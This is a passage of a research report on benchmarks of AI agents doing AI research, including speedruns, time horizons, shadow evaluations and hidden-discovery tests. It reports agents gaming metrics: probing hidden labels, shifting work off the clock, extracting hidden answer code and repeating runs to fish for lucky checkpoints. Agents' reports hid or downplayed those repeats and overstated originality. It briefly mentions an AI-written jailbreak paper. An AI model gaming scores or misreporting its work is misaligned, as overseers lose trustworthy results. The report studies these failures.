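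### The nanoGPT speedrun

Code that many people have already optimised is harder to improve. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy in the shortest time on eight high-end chips. Contestants build on one another's records. METR (2026) considers it a small-scale version of AI companies' training, with a public history that roughly shows how much human effort each improvement took.

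Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for them, used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers at each step) and a few related settings, but not the model or the data.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, worked on the speedrun for about two weeks. They did about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours. The Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

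The agents relied on people in two ways. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules. The Claude agent repeatedly declared its work finished and waited for instructions, although it had been told to continue. The agents also took many of their best ideas from methods that human contestants had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

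Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports tests of 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the latest human claim was 2,600. To register a record, an agent had to train its program eight times from random starting points that it could not change. The average error had to be far enough below the target that luck alone would produce such a result only about once in a thousand tries.

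| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Length of run in days | Share of gap to human record closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

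Fable 5, working offline, beat the record that the May agents had set with access to other people's ideas. It saved 280 steps on the first day, then slowed sharply, saving another 284 over roughly the next week.

Small differences in the table mean little because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. Prime Intellect also usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising.

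Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, but the stronger ones tested them better. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single unlucky run or a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. More than 60 runs measured the noise in the results instead of trusting the slightly wrong figure in their instructions, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. Judging noisy evidence is part of research taste, so this test measures more than coding speed. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was due to the contest or to a real limit of the models.

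The models have continued to improve. In September 2026, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on a low-budget version of the speedrun.

So far this has had little visible effect on the public contest. METR counted five contributions credited to AI, together making up a fairly small share of the total progress. It also examined six other long-running optimisation problems, from chess programs to file compression, and found no clear acceleration in any. METR calls this a puzzle, given how many successes AI companies have announced. One possible explanation is that the companies keep their improvements private.

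### Weak models teaching strong ones

Both speed tasks reward small changes to a working program. Anthropic researchers wanted a scored problem with more room for ideas, and chose one from AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. To study this on a small scale, researchers have a weak model label some data, then train a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They try to find a training method that makes the strong model do better than the weak one.

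The score uses the same formula as before. The starting result is the weak model's accuracy, and the reference is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A score of 0 means the strong model is only as accurate as the weak model that labeled its training data, and 1 means the mistakes in those labels did not reduce its accuracy.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two small public models predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and recovered 97%. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

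Nobody gave the agents a procedure. Each worked separately, posted findings to a shared forum and could copy the others' code. One of their methods kept only the half of the training data where the weak model's label best fitted the labels of similar examples, and it recovered 75% of the gap.

Researchers still helped by giving each agent a different broad direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and scored lower. But a fixed sequence of research steps made them perform worse, because it led them to run full experiments before quickly checking whether an idea made sense.

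The gap between 23% and 97% somewhat exaggerates the difference in ability. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, which let them tune their methods to the test.

Testing the methods elsewhere is therefore a better way to measure what the agents found. Clark (2026), in *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4*, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on programming problems, the latter still twice the human baseline. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

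Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. They used the method that had recovered 78% on the small models, rather than the one that had recovered 97%. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not adapt the method well, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand. A company that wants better large models would have to repeat much of the search at a larger, more expensive scale.

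A later experiment got further with a large model. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 agents propose fixes for bad behaviour, such as flattering the user, in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, the best fix closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released version, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The agents mostly refined published methods, and 98% of their proposals for flattery used the same known technique.

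### When agents exploit the metric

Wen and colleagues tried hard to make their test resistant to cheating, but the agents found ways around it that none of the researchers had predicted. An agent could discover a hidden label by changing one prediction, submitting again, and seeing whether the score went up. On the programming data, agents ran the programs to see which were correct, so they no longer needed the weak model's labels. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. For these reasons, the researchers used the chat data for their main result.

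A contest based on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, shows how much exploits can inflate a score. Contestants try to train a program to recognise 94% of the pictures in the shortest time on a single chip. An AI system from Hiverge holds the acknowledged record of 1.98 seconds. In one experiment, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts to beat that record, and Opus and GPT-5.5 failed.

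Fable found a real improvement. It trained on shrunken pictures first and moved to full-sized ones later, a common technique in other image-recognition contests that nobody had used in this one. It also found ways to gain time without making the training more efficient:

- It moved some of the data preparation to before the clock started.
- It submitted near-identical programs again and again in the hope of landing on a faster machine.
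- It added an untimed 60-second pause so that the chip could cool down and then run slightly faster.

Timings during the experiment suggested an improvement of about 22%. After the experimenters removed the exploits from the best program and ran it 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%, with a time of 1.828 seconds. METR lists that time as a claim the contest has not yet acknowledged.

Some of the exploits came after Fable had declared its work complete. The scaffold automatically prompted it to keep improving until it had used up its budget, and by then it had few honest ideas left. In its notes, Fable used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm or the code that ran it, which suggests it could distinguish these from exploits. An instruction never to stop may get the most out of an agent, but it also makes the score less trustworthy toward the end of a run.

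### The time horizon

Each of these tests has its own scale, so a 52-fold speed-up cannot be compared with closing 97% of a gap. METR's "time horizon" puts many tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed in half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

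METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to do most of them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

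*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when *t* = *h*. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

The curve averages over tasks that are easy or hard for reasons other than length. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

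The human times also come from people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code would often finish sooner, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do a day of that employee's work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of using automatic scores, their performance dropped substantially.

Subject to those limits, the figures have risen steeply. Anthropic cites METR's figures of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that, a 180-fold increase in about two years. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, at which point METR could no longer measure reliably with its tasks.

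METR had been running out of long tasks for some time. Most of the tasks behind its original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). Estimating a model's 50% horizon requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. If it can do almost all of them, a few odd failures determine the result. Longer tasks are expensive to add, because one human attempt at a 200-hour task costs $30,000 at $150 an hour, and a reliable estimate needs several attempts.

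Cheating is a second obstacle. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts.

Early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing software, suggest that models can handle some much longer tasks. METR reported in April 2026 that agents had completed some tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a program of 16,000 lines.

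METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But the models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, and a single time horizon for "research" would hide this difference.

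### The expenditure horizon

Time horizons also ignore cost. The computing for an agent that matches a person's result may cost a few dollars or many thousands. METR therefore proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent gives better value only below that budget.

METR tried this on the original nanoGPT contest, where the score is training time. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500. If *A*(*x*) is the percentage improvement that an agent achieves with *x* dollars, then its expenditure horizon is the budget *x*\* at which

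*A*(*x*\*) = *x*\* / 2,500

With $3,000 to spend, an agent with a horizon of $3,000 achieves a 1.2% improvement, the same as a person would. With $10,000, a person could expect an improvement of about 4%, and the agent would achieve less.

Six agents each had a budget of about $10,000, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. Older models such as GPT-5 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR remeasured their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but their progress soon slowed. Running a second copy would not simply double the gain. One possible explanation is METR's "apple-picking" model, in which agents can reach only some of the possible improvements and soon use those up.

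The dollar figures are rough, because METR's scaffold spent most of the money on experiments, probably inefficiently, and the value of the contributors' time is uncertain. But METR argues that lower costs would not change the horizons dramatically while the agents' progress levels off so early. The method explains how the same kind of agent can speed up one program 52-fold and struggle to gain a few per cent on another. Anthropic's starting code left many easy improvements to make, while the nanoGPT contestants had already found most of the easy improvements to their code.

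An agent would have no expenditure horizon if its progress never fell behind a person's, however much both spent. METR suggests that an agent for which this held across all of frontier AI research would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

The measure also leaves out people who work with agents, but METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial that included them. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that adapts an existing model to new data. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The trial compared two models, so it does not show how either group would have done without AI.

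### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematics suits automatic scoring better than AI research does. A proof needs no training runs, and its correctness does not depend on chance. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Agents have recently made much more progress in mathematics than in the speedruns.

According to METR, AI had contributed to solving three problems from well-known lists by August 2026. Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, and an OpenAI model solved half of another.

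In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Anthropic's account of its own work on the problem, which METR quotes, a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR points out that simple prompts like this can hide the expertise that goes into choosing problems, training models and verifying solutions.

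Two results from October concern the limits of computation. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Known methods took about *n*² steps, and many computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, a paper that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams released on 5 October 2026, disproved that assumption with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent alone would save only about 1% of the steps. The result matters because researchers had used the assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

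3-SAT is a logic problem in which a computer must set *n* variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that the worst-case time needed to solve it grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI released a refutation by its AI on 26 October. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a proof that Lean had checked. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

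## Tests of open-ended research

Speed contests and formal proofs suit agents because someone has already defined success, but much AI research begins without such a definition. Suppose a team wants to know why a language model's answers get worse in long conversations. It has to choose which explanations to consider. The model might lose track of what the user wrote early on, or its training data might have contained few long conversations. The team also has to decide what evidence would settle the question. For example, if answers stay just as bad when the important facts come at the end of the conversation, losing track of early text is probably not the cause. If a month of experiments gives mixed results, the team has to judge whether the idea is wrong or the experiments were too small.

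An agent working on a scored task doesn't have to make most of these decisions. When it tries a bad idea, the score drops, usually within minutes or hours, so it seldom has to abandon a week's work because of ambiguous evidence.

Researchers have tried three ways of testing agents on work that does involve these decisions:

| Method | What the agent does | Who judges | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
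| Blind peer review | Writes a paper for a conference | Reviewers who do not know who wrote it | Verdicts are noisy, and developers can leave out their failures |
| Expert grading | Answers a question that experts have already studied | Those experts | Slow and expensive, so samples are tiny |
| Hidden discovery | Looks for a method as good as one that people recently found | A score, and people who check where the gain came from | A discovery stops being hidden once newer models have read about it |

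### AI-written papers under peer review

The AI Scientist-v2, which organizes its experiments in a tree, produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the system's makers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported a bigger success the same year, when ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper written by its system, Zochi, for the main proceedings. The paper presented an automated way to get a language model to break its safety rules over several messages. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the conference's reviewers.

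These acceptances are weak evidence of research ability, partly because peer review is noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

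Another problem is that developers don't have to report failed submissions. If each paper from a system has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can announce only the accepted ones. The three AI Scientist-v2 papers were selected from a larger set.

Reviewers also have little time to check the work behind a paper. NeurIPS asks them to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line. One study that Fujimura cites found that leaked test data, badly chosen benchmarks and selective reporting are much easier to detect from an agent's logs and code than from its finished paper. The AI Scientist-v2's successful paper had a fault of this kind, an overlap between its training and test data.

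Fujimura avoided the selection problem by reporting every run. In all five final runs, the agent produced a complete paper, and AI reviewers from two other model families judged the papers to be at or near workshop level. But this evaluation replaces human judges with language models, whose reliability is in doubt. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one such judge, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, "cannot be trusted in isolation".

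### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who knew the subject well enough not to be fooled by a polished paper. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. They then asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on the question, to grade the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their work.

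The team ran this test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and was about the "personas" of language models, meaning their stable patterns of behaviour. Its question was whether traits such as cheerfulness correspond to directions in a model's internal numbers, so that someone could measure, adjust and combine them.

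The other paper, led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables, such as clinical or financial records. Their accuracy can fall when new data differ from the examples they were given. This is hard to notice because the correct answers often arrive late or not at all. The agent had to design an alarm that would sound when accuracy dropped, but not when the data changed in harmless ways. The alarm also had to rely on a feature specific to this kind of model, so that the same idea would not work as well on an ordinary one.

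Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for graphics chips, and full control of a computer with internet access. It could create helper agents and check how much time and money remained. One helper read only the finished paper and filled in a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

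The team gave no advice about either question, but it repaired a fault in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper. It also extended the five-day deadline by a day, because the agents had submitted papers that their own reviewer rejected, along with lists of what they would do with more time.

The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
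| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Nguyen's main objection was that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded without justification that no such signal could. The alarm it recommended instead closely resembled published methods. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found the experimental choices "bizarre" and suspected that the agent had made them after seeing the results.

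Before the experiments, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn a weak accept or better, so the rejections were not very surprising. The logs are more informative than the scores because they show where the work went wrong.

### Five ways the agents failed

The team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs and identified five recurring failures. The most basic was poor judgment about what good research requires. The personas agent studied five traits that it appeared to have picked by hand. It measured each trait mainly by the share of words in the model's output that came from a list for that trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words, so a high count is weak evidence that anything deeper has changed. The tables agent tested its alarm mostly on data it had altered artificially.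 On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on those data and only 0.60 on real changes.

The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination. The tables agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a weak reject. The agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, where a researcher might have redesigned the experiment or reframed the question. One AI reviewer eventually complained of "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". Africa wrote in a progress report that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

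Better feedback alone would not have fixed this. The AI reviews already included many of the human experts' objections, such as the one about hand-picked traits, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave everything similar weight. When reviewers disagreed, both agents trusted the most lenient one too much. It was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

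A third failure was not knowing when to start again. The tables agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then changed the goal, arguing that no alarm of the required kind could exist, and spent the rest of the project supporting that claim. It could have given the problem to a helper with no knowledge of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used helpers in this way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that there was nothing worth publishing.

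Fourth, the agents had little sense of their resources. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that this is because the agents learned about work from human writing. The agents did not seem to recognise that they could revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, when a person could do so only a few times.

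The last failure was that the agents gradually lost track of their instructions. The team had told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a helper judged that they had done enough. The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods, but it tried one, saw some encouraging results, and settled on it after five hours. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its prepaid $60 review from the strongest outside tool. The scaffold has to compress an agent's context repeatedly during a project of several days, and the team thinks this made the agents follow their instructions less closely.

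To find out whether the scaffold had caused the problems, the team repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Nearly all of them recurred, although the new agent wasted its budget in the opposite way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small tests of one idea after another. Most of the money was gone before it began to test a solution on a larger scale, and it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It did improve on the original run by finding a dataset with real changes to test on.

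An attempt to have AI repair the scaffold also failed. After earlier pilot runs, the team gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to prevent the failures in them. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, which was close to the mistake it was supposed to fix.

### What the agents did well, and the limits of the study

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and managed rented graphics chips without help. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system folder, the tables agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve.

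The reviewers also thought well of the literature searches and of the agents' opening hypotheses, which resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. Training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave in many others. The personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect, a result that Africa found notable.

The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, though most of the collaborators had predicted selective reporting. The agents dropped attractive early claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The logs also showed a security lapse: an agent had saved an access token in its code repository.

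Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. This could have lowered the scores by a point or so, but it is unlikely to explain scores this low, particularly since the agents' own reviewer never accepted the papers either.

The lack of a comparable human attempt is a more serious limitation. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing time, so the study does not show what a good researcher would have achieved in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they set only one question from each paper, chose the budgets with the authors' advice, and found that the agents left much of the money unspent. A larger budget alone would therefore probably not have made the agents' papers publishable. But a human researcher with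 the same deadline might also have produced something unpublishable.

The team also disclosed that some of its core members are known for arguing that recursive self-improvement is unlikely to lead to runaway superintelligence soon. It recruited collaborators who disagreed and released the reviews along with much of the other evidence. Some of those collaborators saw errors of reasoning or a premature commitment to one idea in the logs where the core team saw a lack of creativity.

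Stronger models were available even then. The team could not test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Rediscovering a hidden method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval depends less on a reviewer's opinion. It tests whether an agent can match a recent human discovery that is missing from the agent's training data. Owen (2026) reports the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and Owen and Bye (2026) summarize them in a shorter article with the same title.

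The hidden discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. Developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO to address a weakness in the usual approach. The model receives a single number for each attempt, which can show that a long program failed but not which part was wrong. Many tasks also provide written feedback, such as an error message. SDPO uses the model as its own teacher to turn that feedback into more detailed guidance about the attempt.

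Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and 3,000 chip-hours each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a better method. They had to think of ideas, implement them, interpret the results and decide when to stop. A score measured the final improvement but didn't indicate which kind of idea to pursue.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Its gain also seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

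Both agents' reports made their results look better than they were. When their methods stalled, the agents repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such work carefully, which would use up part of the time the agents save.

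Sol had behaved better in the shadow evaluation, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The two tasks differed in many ways, but one plausible reason for the difference in behavior is that only Epoch's agents had a number to beat. If so, how much a laboratory can trust an agent's report may depend on how it sets the task as well as which model it uses.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch had finished its report, and they did better than the earlier models. But their more recent training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the method, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Their higher scores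 therefore can't be read as progress in discovery. To repeat the test fairly, Epoch needs a human discovery for each generation of models that is too recent to be in their training data.

The newer models' results are still evidence about the rest of the work, because even the agents that knew the method, and a separate Fable 5 agent that received the text of the paper, failed to match the original result. The engineering went smoothly in the shadow evaluations, but the two experiments set different standards. An experiment can run without errors and still use the wrong settings, which makes a good idea look bad. Fable 5.1 had to decide whether its failures were due to SDPO or to its own implementation of it. The published result suggests that the implementation was at fault.

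The comparison with SDPO is also demanding because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded. Researchers around the world try many training methods, and the ones that work are more likely to become well-known papers. A typical human team with 3,000 chip-hours might also have found nothing. The experiment shows that these agents could not produce a good new training method on demand, but comparing their success rate with that of researchers would require many more hidden discoveries and some human attempts.

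### Choosing the next step

Both experiments judge whole projects, which makes them expensive and leaves few data points. Anthropic instead tested individual choices about what to do next. It collected sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment where the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the result. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better.

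Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the person's choice in 51% of 129 such moments. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so in 64%. Anthropic regards this as an early sign that models are getting better at the judgment calls that research depends on.

The sample favours the models because Anthropic chose moments where the person had gone wrong. To check whether the judge was biased toward Claude's suggestions, Anthropic ran a second test on 127 moments where the person's next move had been strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in that test.

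A rough calculation combines the two results. If the researcher goes wrong at a share *p* of all decisions and chooses well at the rest, the model's overall rate of winning is:

0.64 · *p* + 0.20 · (1 − *p*)

This reaches one half only when *p* is about 0.68. Mythos Preview would therefore match these researchers overall only if the researchers chose poorly in about two-thirds of their decisions. Real decisions do not divide neatly into good and bad, and 20% is an approximate figure for several models, but it is hard to infer parity with skilled researchers from these numbers.

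The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress, since the models faced the same moments. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew the result of the human's choice but had to guess the result of the alternative. A proposal that sounds sensible can fail for reasons that appear only when someone tries it. The test also covers only single steps. The shadow agents made many reasonable small decisions, such as running another check when a reviewer asked for one, in projects they should have abandoned.

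### Is research taste a separate barrier?

People who disagree about how soon AI could do research alone often disagree about research taste. Some think it is a distinct ability that today's methods may never produce, however good models become at coding. Others expect models to acquire it eventually, like any other skill.

The failures above support the first view, especially because the agents had already mastered so much of the technical work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect agents to bring rapid progress wherever a program can check success, as in making existing models cheaper to run, but they do not think this kind of progress will add up to broad self-improvement. They qualify this prediction in a footnote, where they allow that some kinds of AI progress may have bottlenecks while others have none.

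The record of improvements to AI software also suggests that AI contributions differ in kind from the best human ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts small optimizations with deeper contributions, such as Muon, a new optimizer that people developed in 2024. Muon cut the training time in the nanoGPT speedrun by 21% in one step. In a different contest, an AI method wrote a kernel more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The expert engineers who set the task judged its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". None of the agents in Prime Intellect's speedruns found a fundamentally new method either.

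Models have helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. This is strong evidence that they can have new ideas when a mathematician has already chosen a worthwhile question and the model can use a proof checker to find out whether it has succeeded. The results are less informative about whether a model can judge which of its own questions deserves a month of computing time.

Anthropic leans toward the second view. It points out that models once struggled to explain jokes, reason about other people's beliefs and solve linguistic riddles, but later became good at all three. Prime Intellect's results partly fit this pattern, because the stronger models in its contest chose better experiments and read noisy results more carefully. We would not expect taste to improve along with other abilities if it were entirely separate from general ability.

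Kirgis and colleagues supported their findings partly by citing models' failure to learn from experience, a weakness that has already shrunk. Epoch had several models play a complicated board game repeatedly and keep notes on what they learned. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve even after 30 attempts. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports later tests in which Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models became the first to improve substantially, after only ten games. Learning from a game is easier than learning from research, because each game ends quickly with a clear result. But failing to learn from experience was a large part of what went wrong in the shadow evaluations, and it no longer looks like a fixed property of language models.

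The newest models still fall short on ordinary professional work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on jobs that Epoch's staff regularly do, including planning research projects, by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In an earlier attempt, models had failed every task set by one of Epoch's researchers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The tasks also include work such as graphic design, so the scores only partly reflect research ability. They fit steady improvement better than a plateau, though they do not rule out a later plateau.

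Much of the dispute is about whether developers can train taste. Reinforcement learning requires a score, and for most skills that models have mastered quickly, such as coding, one is easy to compute. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' reviewer rejected the bad papers even though the agents could not write good ones. If models can judge research better than they can do it, developers could use their verdicts as the score. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot confirm it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing it would require giving the same reviewer a mixture of strong and weak papers.

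Developers could also ask experts which research ideas look promising and train a model on their answers. Two studies that Fujimura cites show the risk. Human judges rated research ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from experts, though slightly less feasible. When researchers carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared. A model trained on the judges' first impressions would have learned to produce ideas that sound good. To learn which ideas work, it would need the results of many finished projects, each of which would use experimental compute.

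## How much agents speed up AI companies' own research

AI companies now use agents heavily in their own research. It is harder to tell how much faster AI improves as a result, because most of the published figures measure something else. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | Typical measure | Why it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent activity | Hours that agents run, or text they produce | Much of the work may fail or go unused |
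| Output | Code accepted, experiments run | The code or experiments may be worth little |
| Researcher productivity | Valuable research done per person | Other steps, such as waiting for chips, may hold up the project |
| Pace of AI progress | Yearly gains in models' abilities or efficiency | More staff and more chips also raise it |

### Agent activity

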